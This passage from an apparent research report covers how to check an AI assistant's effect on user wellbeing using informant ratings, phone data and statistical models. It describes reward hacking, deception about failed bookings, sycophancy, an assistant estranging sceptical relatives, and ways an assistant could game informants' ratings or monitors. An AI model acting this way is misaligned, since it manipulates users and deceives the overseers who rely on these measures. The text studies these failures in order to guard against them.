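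Even so, these decisions are too rare to reveal much about an individual user. In most of the surveys, about 10% of people changed jobs in a given year, about 10% moved, and 1–2% separated from a partner. At that rate, about six users in a thousand would change jobs in any three weeks, and the rest could be happy with their work or waiting for a better offer.

Even with large groups, the comparison is slow. Suppose an assistant makes work more bearable and reduces the share of users who change jobs in a year from 10% to 9.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a company would need to follow about 55,000 people with the assistant and 55,000 without it for a year. To detect the same relative fall in separations, from 1.5% to 1.425%, it would need about 400,000 people with partners in each group. By the time it had the results, the company would probably have replaced the assistant several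 times.

It is also unclear whether the company should want more or fewer people to leave. Kaiser and Oswald treat leaving as a sign that someone was dissatisfied beforehand, but leaving may also be good for that person. An assistant that helps people out of bad jobs would raise the number who quit, and so would one that makes people unhappy at work. Asking people about their job satisfaction before and after they leave might distinguish the two, but the company would then be relying on self-reports again. The surveys asked people to rate particular parts of life, so the results don't show how well overall life satisfaction would predict the same decisions.

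The assistant can also influence these decisions. People ask it whether to leave a job, and about three quarters of participants who got personal advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial said they had followed it. If a user quits on the assistant's advice, the decision reflects that advice as well as the user's feelings about the job.

### Ranking the markers

The table lists the most useful cross-checks first. The order is a judgement, because no study has compared these markers in users of the same assistant.

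| Marker | Independence from the assistant | Speed | Evidence that it tracks wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with other people, from sound recordings | Fairly high | Days | Moderate, including changes within a person |
| Leaving a job, partner or home | Fairly high, unless the user asked for advice | A year or more | Good, but for satisfaction with that part of life |
| Calls, app use and screen time | Medium, because chatting adds to screen time | Days | Weak |
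| Written answers about one's own wellbeing | Low | Same day | Strong agreement with rating scales |
| Chats with the assistant | Very low | Same day | Little so far |

Written answers rank below phone logs as a check on self-reported wellbeing, even though the evidence for them is much stronger, because they are also self-reports. A company might well replace its 0-to-10 question with written answers, but it would then need something else to check them against.

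Sound recordings come first mainly because other people can judge from them how much company the user has. But a voice assistant could undermine this advantage, because software that only detects speech would count an evening spent talking to the assistant as an evening with a friend.

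## What a disagreement between sources can prove

Suppose a company compares its users' self-reports with a second source, and the self-reports rise while the second source shows no change. The assistant may have inflated the self-reports, or it may have improved users' lives in a way the second source missed. A small mathematical model helps show how much evidence the company would need to distinguish between these two explanations.

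### A model of the two ratings

The model has one equation for a user's self-report (S) and one for an informant's rating of the same user (I):

S = aW + M + e

I = bW + hS + u

W is the user's wellbeing, which nobody observes directly. S, I and W are all in standard deviations from the average, so a user with W = 1 is one standard deviation better off than average. The number a is how strongly self-reports respond to wellbeing. Zou and colleagues' figure of .60 for self-rated life satisfaction is a reasonable value. M is the assistant's influence on the answer, apart from any influence it has by changing wellbeing. The good mood that follows a well-timed compliment belongs in M, but if the assistant improves someone's life by helping them sleep better, that improvement belongs in W. The term e covers everything else that affects the answer, such as ordinary moods and misremembering.

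In the second equation, b measures how strongly the informant's rating responds to what they can see of the user's wellbeing, and h measures how much informants repeat what they hear. S stands in for what users say about their lives in general. If h is 0.2 and a man starts describing his life one standard deviation more favourably, his sister's rating of him will rise by 0.2 even if she has noticed nothing herself. The term u contains the informant's own errors.

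A rise in self-reports is a genuine gain if it comes from W and a false gain if it comes from M. In ordinary surveys, M is zero. If the errors are also unrelated to wellbeing and to each other, the correlation between self-reports and informants' ratings is ab + h. Users and informants agree partly because both respond to the user's wellbeing (ab) and partly because informants have listened to users (h).

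### One user

Self-ratings and informants' ratings correlate at about .42, so if a woman rates her life one standard deviation above average, the best prediction of her sister's rating of her life is 0.42 standard deviations above average. This prediction is very rough, because a correlation of .42 leaves 1 − .42², or 82%, of the variance in informants' ratings unexplained. Their ratings therefore scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √.82, or 0.91. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 95% of informants' ratings of people with her self-rating will fall between 1.36 standard deviations below average and 2.20 above (0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.91).

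On a 0-to-10 scale with an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.7, the woman would rate her life 8.7, and her sister could easily rate it anywhere from about 5 to 10. Informants would rate about a third of people like her below average, even if none of those people had ever used an assistant.

Now suppose the sister's rating is one standard deviation below average. This apparently serious mismatch is only about 1.9 times as likely if the assistant inflated the woman's answer by one standard deviation as it is if the assistant had no effect. If the company had thought that one user in 20 gave an answer inflated by that much, the sister's rating should raise its estimate of the probability that this user did from 5% to about 9%.

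Even with several informants, the range stays wide. The highest correlation in Sandvik and colleagues' Illinois study, with at least seven informants per student, was .58, which gives a range from −1.02 to 2.18. The range is wider still for change scores. In the earlier example, two raters' change scores correlated at about .21. If a user's self-rating rose by one standard deviation of change, the informant's change could be anywhere from −1.71 to 2.13.

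One mismatched rating therefore provides almost no evidence about what an assistant has done, though a specific observation, such as a wife's report that her husband shows signs of mania, can provide much more.

### Two randomised groups

Averages over many users are more informative because individual errors largely cancel out. Suppose the company randomly gives some users version A of its assistant and others version B, and version A's users rate their lives 0.20 standard deviations higher. Apart from chance, the errors are the same in both groups, which leaves:

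Difference in S = a × (difference in W) + (difference in M)

Difference in I = b × (difference in W) + h × (difference in S)

If the whole gain is genuine, version A's users are better off by 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or 0.33 standard deviations. If informants respond to wellbeing as strongly as users do and don't repeat what they hear, their ratings will also be 0.20 higher. It would be a mistake to multiply 0.20 by the correlation of .42 and expect a difference of 0.08. The correlation is low largely because individual ratings contain a lot of error, and random error makes a group's average less precise without shrinking the expected difference between groups.

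Each group needs n = 15.7 ÷ d² informants, where d is the standardised difference to detect. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.842 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, recommends rounding to 16 and memorising the formula. Because d is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many informants.

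Detecting a difference of 0.20 requires about 392 informants per group, but informants may report less change than users do. In Stieger and colleagues' PEACH coaching trial, observers reported 67% as much change as participants did when the participants wanted to increase a trait, and 38% as much when they wanted to decrease one. These figures are for personality, so they are at best a rough guide to wellbeing.

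| Second source | Expected difference if the gain is genuine | Number needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Informants who respond as strongly as users | 0.20 | 392 |
| Informants at the higher PEACH ratio (0.67) | 0.134 | about 870 |
| Informants at the lower PEACH ratio (0.38) | 0.076 | about 2,700 |
| Behavioural marker that correlates at .10 with self-reports | 0.056 | about 5,100 |

For the last row, the earlier correction for errors in self-reports raises the marker's correlation with wellbeing from .10 to .167 (.10 ÷ .60). Zou and colleagues use the same kind of correction to raise the correlation between household income and wellbeing from .32 to .56. Multiplying .167 by the 0.33 gain in wellbeing gives an expected difference of 0.056. The earlier step-count example needed 109,000 users per group because it assumed a smaller gain and a weaker correlation.

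Collecting ratings before the trial would reduce all these numbers. If informants' ratings before and after the trial correlate at .70, adjusting for the first rating removes 49% (.70²) of the variance, which roughly halves the number needed.

### Why a correlation may not carry over

The correlation of .10 describes how people differ from each other. The figure of 5,100 depends on the strong assumption that the marker will move in the same proportion when an assistant changes someone's wellbeing.

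Similar assumptions have proved wrong in medicine. People with low cholesterol generally have less heart disease, and hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol, so researchers long assumed that the therapy would protect women's hearts after the menopause. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) describes a randomised trial of oestrogen and progestin in which the treatment increased heart problems.

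The paper also shows that even a perfect correlation within each group wouldn't make the assumption safe. Suppose version B's users go out with friends four evenings a month on average, and each evening adds one point of wellbeing, so their average wellbeing is 4. Version A has helped people work out which friends they actually enjoy seeing. Its users average only three evenings, but each adds 1.5 points, so their average wellbeing is 4.5. Evenings out predict wellbeing perfectly within both groups, but a company that compared only evenings out would wrongly conclude that version A had harmed its users.

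The comparison would be reliable if people who went out equally often had the same wellbeing whichever version they used. Statisticians call this the Prentice criterion. Medical researchers can test it by following patients until some have heart attacks. There is no equally accepted outcome for wellbeing, so a company can't test the criterion directly. Informants' ratings depend on a similar assumption, since people who know a user well can still be slow to notice change.

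### When informants report no difference

Suppose the company recruits 392 informants per group and the two groups' average ratings are identical. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.14 to 0.14. The interval excludes 0.20, so if informants respond as strongly as users, at least part of the gain is probably false. But it includes 0.134 and 0.076, the differences that a genuine gain would produce at the PEACH ratios. A trial of this size would miss a genuine gain about 53% of the time at the higher ratio and 81% at the lower one.

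Drug trials have the same problem. US Food and Drug Administration guidance, adopted from an international agreement of 2000, says that a drug can fail to beat a placebo either because it doesn't work or because the trial couldn't have detected its effect. The guidance lists depression and anxiety among the conditions for which effective drugs often fail to beat placebos. This is discouraging for wellbeing research, which also tries to detect small effects in variable ratings.

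One remedy in the guidance is to add a third group that gets a treatment already known to work. If that group does better than the placebo group, the trial could detect an effect. In a trial of an assistant, the third group could use version B and also get some help that clearly improves people's lives. The table shows how the company might interpret the results if self-reports rose by the same amount in this group as in the version A group.

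| Informants of version A's users | Informants of users who got the extra help | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No difference from version B | Higher than version B | A false gain, or a genuine one that informants can't see |
| No difference from version B | No difference from version B | Informants can't detect a gain of this size |
| Higher than version B | Higher than version B | A genuine gain, or informants repeating what they hear |
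| Higher than version B | No difference from version B | Chance, or version A's users talk more about how well they are doing |

To support the first row, the company should compare version A's informants directly with those of the users who got help, because one group can differ significantly from version B while the other doesn't, even when the two groups are nearly the same.

Choosing the extra help is difficult. Most evidence that anything improves wellbeing comes from self-reports, so a company could end up checking its assistant against a programme that only inflates people's answers. It could avoid this by choosing something with an obvious benefit, such as paying the overdue rent of users who are about to lose their homes, but informants would notice that far more easily than a modest improvement in mood. The comparison works best if the extra help produces a gain about as large and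 as visible as the one the assistant is supposed to produce.

The kinds of help being compared should also work in similar ways. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* warns against assuming that a measure validated for one class of drug will work for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and deaths, but another class of drug that lowers cholesterol may not. Similarly, informants who notice the effects of an exercise programme may not notice that someone worries less at night.

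### When informants repeat what they hear

A comparison where the effect is known to be real can show that informants are sensitive enough, but not that they are independent. If version A's gain is entirely false, W is the same in both groups but informants' ratings still differ by h × 0.20, so any positive h makes the false gain look partly confirmed.

Surveys can't show how large h is, because the correlation of .42 equals ab + h and many combinations of b and h fit it. If a is fixed at .60, all four rows of the next table produce that correlation.

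| What informants see for themselves (b) | What they repeat (h) | Informants' difference after a genuine gain of 0.20 | Informants' difference after a false gain of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .70 | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
| .50 | .12 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| .30 | .24 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0 | .42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, informants know only what users have told them, so their ratings can't be used to tell a genuine gain from a false one. This extreme is unlikely, given the earlier evidence that informants notice things for themselves. The case in the third row is harder to rule out, and in it a company could easily mistake a false gain for a small genuine one.

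A larger trial doesn't solve this. With 2,700 informants per group, a company could detect a difference of 0.076, the difference expected from a genuine gain at the lower PEACH ratio. But if h were .38, a false gain would produce the same difference. The company could then be confident that the informants' ratings had risen, but it still wouldn't know whether a genuine or a false gain had caused the rise.

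The size of h also depends on how the assistant influences the answer. A compliment shortly before the weekly question may raise a user's rating for an hour, but his sister never hears about it, so her rating stays the same. If the assistant spends months teaching him to describe his life more favourably, she will hear the new description every time they talk. Informants are therefore a better check on brief mood effects than on slow persuasion.

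### Who takes part

Self-reports and informants' ratings can disagree simply because many users have no informant. Suppose 23% of users have an informant who replies, as in Mund and colleagues' loneliness study. Suppose version A really improves wellbeing, raising self-reports by 0.05 among these users and by 0.245 among everyone else, perhaps because it helps isolated people most. The average self-reported gain is 0.20, but the informants can report only about 0.05. A company that compared the two figures would wrongly suspect that the self-reported gain was false. It should compare informants' ratings only with the self-reports of the same users.

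That comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the users without informants. If version A had inflated only those users' answers, self-reports and informants' ratings would still agree for the 23% the company could check. This is a realistic concern because the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to manipulate only the small group of simulated users who were susceptible.

Participation can also differ between the two versions. The FDA's guidance notes that patients who know they are getting the real drug may be more likely to stay in a trial, and that knowing who gets what can affect how hard researchers try to follow people up. If only the tenth of version A's informants who would have given the lowest ratings didn't reply, while all of version B's did, version A's average would rise by 0.195, almost exactly the gain the company was trying to check.

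Such a loss could happen if the relatives most worried about a user's late-night chats had quarrelled with him over them and stopped answering. The company can reduce the risk by paying informants and recruiting them before it assigns the versions. It should also report how many informants each group lost. At a participation rate of 23%, even 392 informants per group would require inviting about 1,700 users per group, and 2,700 informants would require nearly 12,000.

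### When both raters are right

In the model, any difference between raters that doesn't come from wellbeing or repetition counts as error. Researchers who study children have good reason to question this, because parents, teachers and children often disagree about a child's problems. De Los Reyes, Tyrell and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual, methodological, and measurement factors that disqualify use of measurement invariance techniques*, report that a 1987 meta-analysis of 119 studies found an average correlation of .28 between informants' reports. A 2015 meta-analysis by De Los Reyes and colleagues found the same average in 341 later studies. *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children* notes that agreement in the later studies was higher for problems that are easy to observe, and between informants who saw the child in the same setting.

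*Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) argues that researchers collect several reports because each informant sees something different, but then treat the differences as error. For example, they may analyse only what the reports have in common, or choose one informant's rating as a trial's main outcome. The choice of informant can matter a lot, since estimated effects of psychological treatments for young people range from about 0.3 to more than 0.8 depending on who does the rating.

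When two informants disagree about a child, both could be right, because some children behave differently with different adults. *Introduction to the Special Section* (De Los Reyes, 2011) describes a laboratory study in which researchers watched 327 children aged three to five, each with a parent and with an unfamiliar examiner. Children who were disruptive with the parent tended to be those whom only their parents had reported as disruptive, while children who were disruptive with the examiner tended to be those whom only their teachers had reported.

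A disagreement can also predict something that neither rating predicts alone. In another study that De Los Reyes describes, some parents consistently rated how well they kept track of their children more favourably than the children did. Those children reported more delinquent behaviour two years later, although neither set of ratings predicted this on its own. By analogy, a widening gap between a user's ratings and his wife's might be worth investigating even if nobody knows which of them is right.

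Giannakopoulos and Prassou (2026) reach similar conclusions in *Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence*. They report correlations of about .33 between teenagers' and caregivers' ratings and advise against treating any one informant as generally more accurate.

This research should make a company slower to dismiss a disagreement as noise, but its case for treating disagreements as informative applies only partly to wellbeing. Disruptive behaviour happens in particular places, where an observer can watch it. Life satisfaction is a judgement of a whole life, so it makes little sense to say that someone is satisfied with his life at home but not at work. The argument works better for affect, since someone can be cheerful at home and miserable at work. De Los Reyes and colleagues accept that bias may explain some disagreements between informants. They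 argue that the evidence on children favours real differences in behaviour, but none of those studies involved a system trained to raise one informant's ratings.

De Los Reyes and colleagues recommend that researchers state beforehand whether they expect informants to agree and, if not, what the disagreement would mean. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* tests a related approach, in which researchers choose informants so that they can separate differences between settings from differences between points of view.

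For example, a company might believe that version A helps people relax after work. It could predict that users' partners will report more pleasant evenings, that colleagues will see little change, and that users asked at random times will feel better in the evening but not at midday. If partners and colleagues report no change and only the weekly rating improves, the gain becomes much more likely to be false. Without writing its predictions down first, the company could explain almost any result by claiming that the improvement happened somewhere it hadn't measured.

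## How an assistant could raise the other scores without raising wellbeing

In the model of self-reports and informants' ratings, an assistant could distort an informant's rating only through what the user says. In practice, it could also affect who the informants are, how much they see of the user, and how many steps a phone records. If a company rewards its assistant for these scores, or keeps releasing whichever version scores best, the scores may rise while users' lives stay the same.

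### Why no intention is needed

A model's replies vary at random, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common, whatever the reason for the score. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot to earn hearts, for example, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one that scored best. Suppose one reply in ten suggests telling a relative some good news, and such replies always score highest. At least one of the four replies will then contain the suggestion 34% of the time (1 − .9⁴), and so will the winning reply. If the model learns to make the suggestion that often, the next round raises the share to 81%, and the one after that to nearly 100%. Real training is slower, because the advantage is usually smaller and developers limit how far the model can move from its starting point. None of this requires any intent to mislead the relative, even on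 the model's part.

The 2024 experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to target the 2% of simulated users who were open to manipulation, also shows how hard such behaviour is to remove. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already had safety training. They then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the retrained model stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

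Looking for bad intentions in the model's reasoning would not have helped much. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing, though they caution that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. A company that searched its assistant's reasoning for a plan to fool relatives might likewise find only stated concern for the user.

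*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) later reported related problems when training chatbots on predicted thumbs-up from real users. As with hearts, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. The share of positive ratings also differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the reward model could score a chat by its type instead of its quality. The team stopped using these predictions as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate replies. A model trained to predict relatives' ratings could similarly rely on a chat's topic. If people planning a wedding get high ratings from their families, the assistant could earn a reward for bringing up the wedding.

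All of this can happen without the model having any notion of a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models also learn to act on what they believe their grader, the automated process that scores their work, rewards. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were reversed. Each copy was then given a coding task where it had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the work.

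The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to the grader grew during training. The researchers limit their claims to the tasks they tested, which were mostly coding, so a model that chats about people's lives may behave differently. If it behaved similarly, it might start trying to please relatives after learning that the company surveys them, before training had rewarded it for doing so.

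### Changing what relatives hear

A man asks the assistant to help him write to his sister, and it turns his glum draft into a cheerful one. If his sister then rates his life a little higher, training will favour cheerful drafts.

People do send messages that an assistant has written for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. In one group of conversations, the assistant wrote romantic messages for users over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending. Users appeared to send many of them word for word. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying that the words weren't really theirs. The severe form of each problem the study looked for occurred in fewer than one conversation in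 1,000. But conversations with moderate or severe problems got more thumbs-up than usual, so training on approval could make these problems more common.

A company can limit this by asking informants what they base their answers on. It could ask the sister how often she saw her brother in person that month and what she noticed when she did, such as whether he looked tired. It could also compare informants who live with a user to those who mostly get messages. If version A's users seem better off only to informants who mostly get messages, the difference is more likely to come from the messages than from an improvement in the users' lives.

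### Choosing who gets asked

A user who has to name an informant might ask the assistant whom to choose. The assistant could suggest a friend who has just heard about the user's promotion instead of the brother who keeps lending him money. Both would answer honestly, but the friend would probably rate the user's wellbeing higher.

Choosing favourable informants could have a large effect. If two informants' ratings of the same user correlate at .36, different informants' ratings of one user have a standard deviation of √(1 − .36), or 0.8. The higher of two random draws from a normal distribution averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of four averages 1.03 above it. Naming the more favourable of two possible informants therefore raises the expected rating by 0.56 × 0.8, or 0.45, and naming the most favourable of four raises it by 0.82. An assistant that arranged for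 the most favourable of four to be named for a quarter of its users would raise the group's average by about 0.2, as much as the whole gain in the example of two randomised groups. The real effect would be smaller, because this assumes the assistant knows exactly which informant is most favourable, but even rough guesses could matter.

As an inexpensive remedy, the company can ask new users to list several people before their first conversation, pick one or two at random as informants, and keep asking the same people. If a user later wants to replace an informant, the company should keep using the original one in its comparison.

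### Losing the sceptics

Relatives' average ratings of users' wellbeing rise when the most worried relatives stop answering. Training on those ratings could therefore reward an assistant for damaging a woman's relationship with her mother if the mother distrusts the assistant, because the mother may then stop answering.

Some assistants already encourage this kind of distance. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the assistant called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about those relationships, without first helping the user work out what they wanted.

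Experiments suggest that sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, can have a similar effect on its own. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their past with an assistant that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. After eight turns, people whose assistant took their side rated themselves about one point more in the right on a 1-to-7 scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

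These results are limited evidence of estrangement. There was no neutral assistant for comparison, so some of the difference could come from the disapproving assistant making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended after a single conversation, not whether they made up with anyone. But the preference for the flattering assistant is still a problem for any company that trains on approval, because users would be rewarding the behaviour that makes them slower to repair a quarrel.

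To guard against this, the company should contact informants itself instead of going through the user, and keep contacting them even after they quarrel with the user. It could also recalculate the result as if every informant who dropped out had given a low rating, and check whether the gain remains. If the number of informants falls, the company should find out why rather than automatically count it as harm, because losing touch with a cruel or violent relative may not be a bad outcome.

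### Informants who use the assistant

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are usually harder to exploit than users. The model has no information about the particular person who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This protection disappears when raters talk to the model themselves.

A husband and wife may well use the same assistant. If she tells it she is worried about him, it could reassure her that he is coping well, and she might rate his life higher the next day. It could also raise her rating by putting her in a good mood. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies as better, but nobody asked them to rate another person's life, so this effect on informants is still a guess.

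The company could prefer informants who don't use its assistant, though these will be harder to find as more people use assistants. Otherwise, it could give all informants the same older version, whichever version the user has, so that the assistant's influence on informants is similar in both groups. It should also keep the assistant from reading the list of informants. Sending questionnaires at random times may not be enough, because *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that some effects of manipulative replies on people's behaviour were still present a week later.

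### Recommending whatever the phone records

Training on step counts or call logs rewards an assistant for getting people to walk and make calls, whether or not it does them any good. Another task in Williams and colleagues' experiment had the same structure. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the assistant higher later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but it shows that training can raise a score by changing what users do outside the conversation.

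With real markers, the result would look much more innocent. The assistant might urge a woman with a bad knee to walk every evening, or persuade her to make ten two-minute calls a week to friends she would rather see in person on Sunday. Since walking and phoning friends are good for many people, she and the company might both fail to notice that anything was wrong.

The company could count how often each version of the assistant recommends the recorded behaviour. Suppose version A mentions walking three times as often as version B, and its users take more steps, but their sleep, their mood at random times and their informants' ratings don't change. The extra steps then probably reflect the advice and little else. The company could also keep some markers out of the reward and check those.

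Nobody seems to have trained an assistant on relatives' ratings or step counts, so nobody has observed any of these routes from start to finish. The table shows how much of each route the evidence covers.

| Route | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what relatives hear | Users send personal messages written by an assistant | Relatives then rate the user's life higher |
| Choosing who gets asked | Nothing so far | The whole route |
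| Losing the sceptics | Assistants condemn people in users' lives, and flattered users are less willing to repair conflicts | Worried informants drop out as a result |
| Pleasing informants who use the assistant | People prefer and trust an assistant that takes their side | They also rate a relative's life higher |
| Recommending what the phone records | A trained model pushed simulated users into actions that raised later ratings | An assistant would do the same with walks and calls |

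### People who cheat without any help

Users sometimes fake the records themselves when they have something to gain. Fortune (2016) describes people who attached their trackers to ceiling fans, power tools and hamster wheels to win office fitness competitions. Others used their dogs, which could log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day. Insurers also give people a reason to cheat. *Spoofing Fitness Trackers* (Schneier, 2015) mentions that companies such as John Hancock offered discounts to customers who shared their tracker data. *Looking for a health insurance discount?* (Insurance Business) reports that one person got 11,000 steps by putting a tracker in a sock and running it in a dryer for an hour and a half, while a dog got 2,500. These anecdotes don't show how common such cheating is.

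Software can catch some faked activity. Popular Science's *The Race Between Fitness Trackers And Fitness Cheaters* describes a small study in which 14 people tried to fool a phone app. After the researchers retrained the app on these tricks, its accuracy at telling real activity from fake rose from 38% to 84%. According to New Atlas, they repeated the process up to six times because people kept finding new ways to cheat. The app still couldn't detect when a tracker was on a dog, presumably because the dog really was walking. Such software also wouldn't detect that a user walks only because the assistant keeps telling her to.

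A company can avoid giving users a motive to raise their step counts by paying them for wearing a tracker rather than for steps. It should also ask whether an employer or insurer already pays them for steps.

Informants' motives may bias their ratings. A brother might rate too high out of kindness, or an ex-wife too low out of spite. A mother who knows her son relies on the assistant might rate his life highly so that the company doesn't take the assistant away.

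The best evidence on this comes from a study of small businesses. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, put 1,345 business owners in an Indian city into groups of about five neighbours and asked them to rank each other on measures such as profits and household income. They told half of the owners that the rankings were only for research, and the other half that the person their group ranked highest would get extra tickets in a lottery for a $100 grant. Among those told about the grant, the correlation between the rankings and the true figures was 30% to 34% lower, and people favoured their relatives and close friends. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the main findings and found one minor coding error.

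A few lottery tickets are a small prize, so informants might well slant their answers if they thought a relative could lose an assistant he depends on. The company should therefore make sure that no single rating has consequences for the user, tell informants so, and never show users what their informants wrote.

### Paying informants for honest answers

Hussam and colleagues also tested peer prediction, a way to pay people for honesty when nobody can check their answers. It scores each person's report by how well it predicts what others report. In their version, people answer a question and also predict how others will answer it. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each say whether Tom is satisfied with his life. The company takes Anna's prediction, raises it if Ben answered yes or lowers it if he answered no, and pays Ben more the closer the adjusted prediction is to Carl's answer. If Ben thinks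 Tom is satisfied, he has reason to expect Carl is more likely to say yes than Anna supposed, so an honest answer should pay best. Ben also earns money for the accuracy of his own prediction.

In India, the payments made people's rankings of each other substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but did little to improve what people said about themselves. In earlier fieldwork, *Paying for the Truth* (Roth and Rigol, 2016) also found that honest answers gave people the highest expected payment under this rule.

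But the business owners had little chance to coordinate. They didn't know beforehand what the researchers would ask, and each answered behind a screen. The researchers told them that honesty would pay but didn't explain how the rule worked. They acknowledge that people might behave differently once they learn the rule from experience. A family that answers every three months has plenty of time to learn the rule and discuss it.

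Informants can earn more by coordinating their answers than by answering honestly. Suppose a simpler scheme pays two informants £1 each if they agree on whether Tom's wellbeing is above or below average. If their honest ratings correlate at .36, they will agree about 62% of the time and earn 62p each on average. If both always answer "above", they earn £1 every time. The more elaborate rule has the same weakness, because if Anna, Ben and Carl all answer yes and predict that everyone else will too, their predictions are perfect and they all get the maximum.

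Such coordination can happen without any agreement. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) consider students who mark each other's essays. The students could all give matching marks by glancing at an essay's length or spelling mistakes instead of reading it carefully. Gao et al. prove that when people share an easy signal like this, a broad class of payment rules that use only their reports can't guarantee that honesty earns everyone the most.

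Tom's family and friends share such a signal because they have all heard him say how he is doing. Paying them to predict each other's answers would reward them for repeating what he said, but the company wants to know what they have noticed themselves. If the assistant has taught Tom to describe his life more favourably, the payments would help spread that distortion to their answers.

Choosing informants who don't know each other would help against deliberate collusion. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) argues that no payment rule can prevent collusion if everyone can join in and compensate each other, but that a rule can resist it if some people stay outside the group. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of the field, concludes that preventing every form of collusion is probably impossible. Informants who have never met could also still repeat the same story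 if the user told it to all of them.

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. A trusted marker, such as a teaching assistant, grades a few essays at random. Students who graded those essays earn more for agreeing with the marker, and everyone else gets a fixed amount. This gives stronger guarantees than the peer-prediction rules they examined and needs fewer trusted marks. Wellbeing has no equivalent of the teaching assistant, since even a skilled interviewer would depend largely on what the user told her. A company would probably do better to pay informants a flat fee and check simple facts, such as whether they have seen the user since the last questionnaire.

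## Reward term, constraint or separate audit

A company that has recruited honest informants still has to decide how to use their ratings. It could add them to the reward, so that training maximises a weighted sum of self-reports, informants' ratings and perhaps a behavioural score. It could instead use the lowest of these scores as the reward. It could also keep self-reports as the reward but require informants' ratings to stay above a minimum. Or it could keep informants' ratings out of training and use them only in a held-out audit of the trained model.

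### An example with two tricks

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant can divide a conversation between three activities. If it spends the whole conversation on real help, self-reports rise by 0.20 standard deviations and informants' ratings by 0.15. If it spends the conversation on lifting users' moods just before they answer, self-reports rise by 0.50 and informants' ratings stay the same. If it spends the conversation on coaching users in what to tell their informants, informants' ratings rise by 0.40 and self-reports stay the same. Each effect is proportional to the share of the conversation spent on that activity.

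With an equal-weight sum, real help scores 0.35, coaching 0.40 and mood-lifting 0.50. Training would therefore favour mood-lifting, as it would if the company had no informants.

The lowest-score rule gives no reward for either trick alone, but it rewards a mix of the two more than real help. An assistant that spends 44% of its effort on mood-lifting and 56% on coaching raises both scores by 0.22, whereas real help earns 0.15.

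Combining the two scores differently wouldn't solve this. The assistant could match the scores it would get from real help by putting 40% of its effort into mood-lifting and 37.5% into coaching, then use the remaining 22.5% to raise both scores further. Any formula that uses only these two scores, and gives a higher reward when both are higher, will therefore reward mood-lifting and coaching more than real help.

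Now suppose coaching yields only 0.10, perhaps because the company picks informants at random and asks what they have seen for themselves. Under the lowest-score rule, the best mix of tricks then scores 0.08, less than the 0.15 for real help. Under the equal-weight sum, mood-lifting still scores highest, and help would score higher only if informants' ratings had more than two thirds of the weight. Under the lowest-score rule, the assistant spends all its effort on help if coaching yields less than 0.15, mixes help with coaching between 0.15 and 0.25, and uses only tricks above 0.25.

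A constraint that only stops informants' ratings from falling would have no effect here, because mood-lifting doesn't lower them. The table therefore assumes a constraint that requires the ratings to rise by at least 0.10.

| Placement of informants' ratings | If coaching yields 0.40 | If coaching yields 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | All mood-lifting | All mood-lifting |
| Lowest score | 44% mood-lifting, 56% coaching | All real help |
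| Limit (a rise of at least 0.10) | 75% mood-lifting, 25% coaching | 67% real help, 33% mood-lifting |
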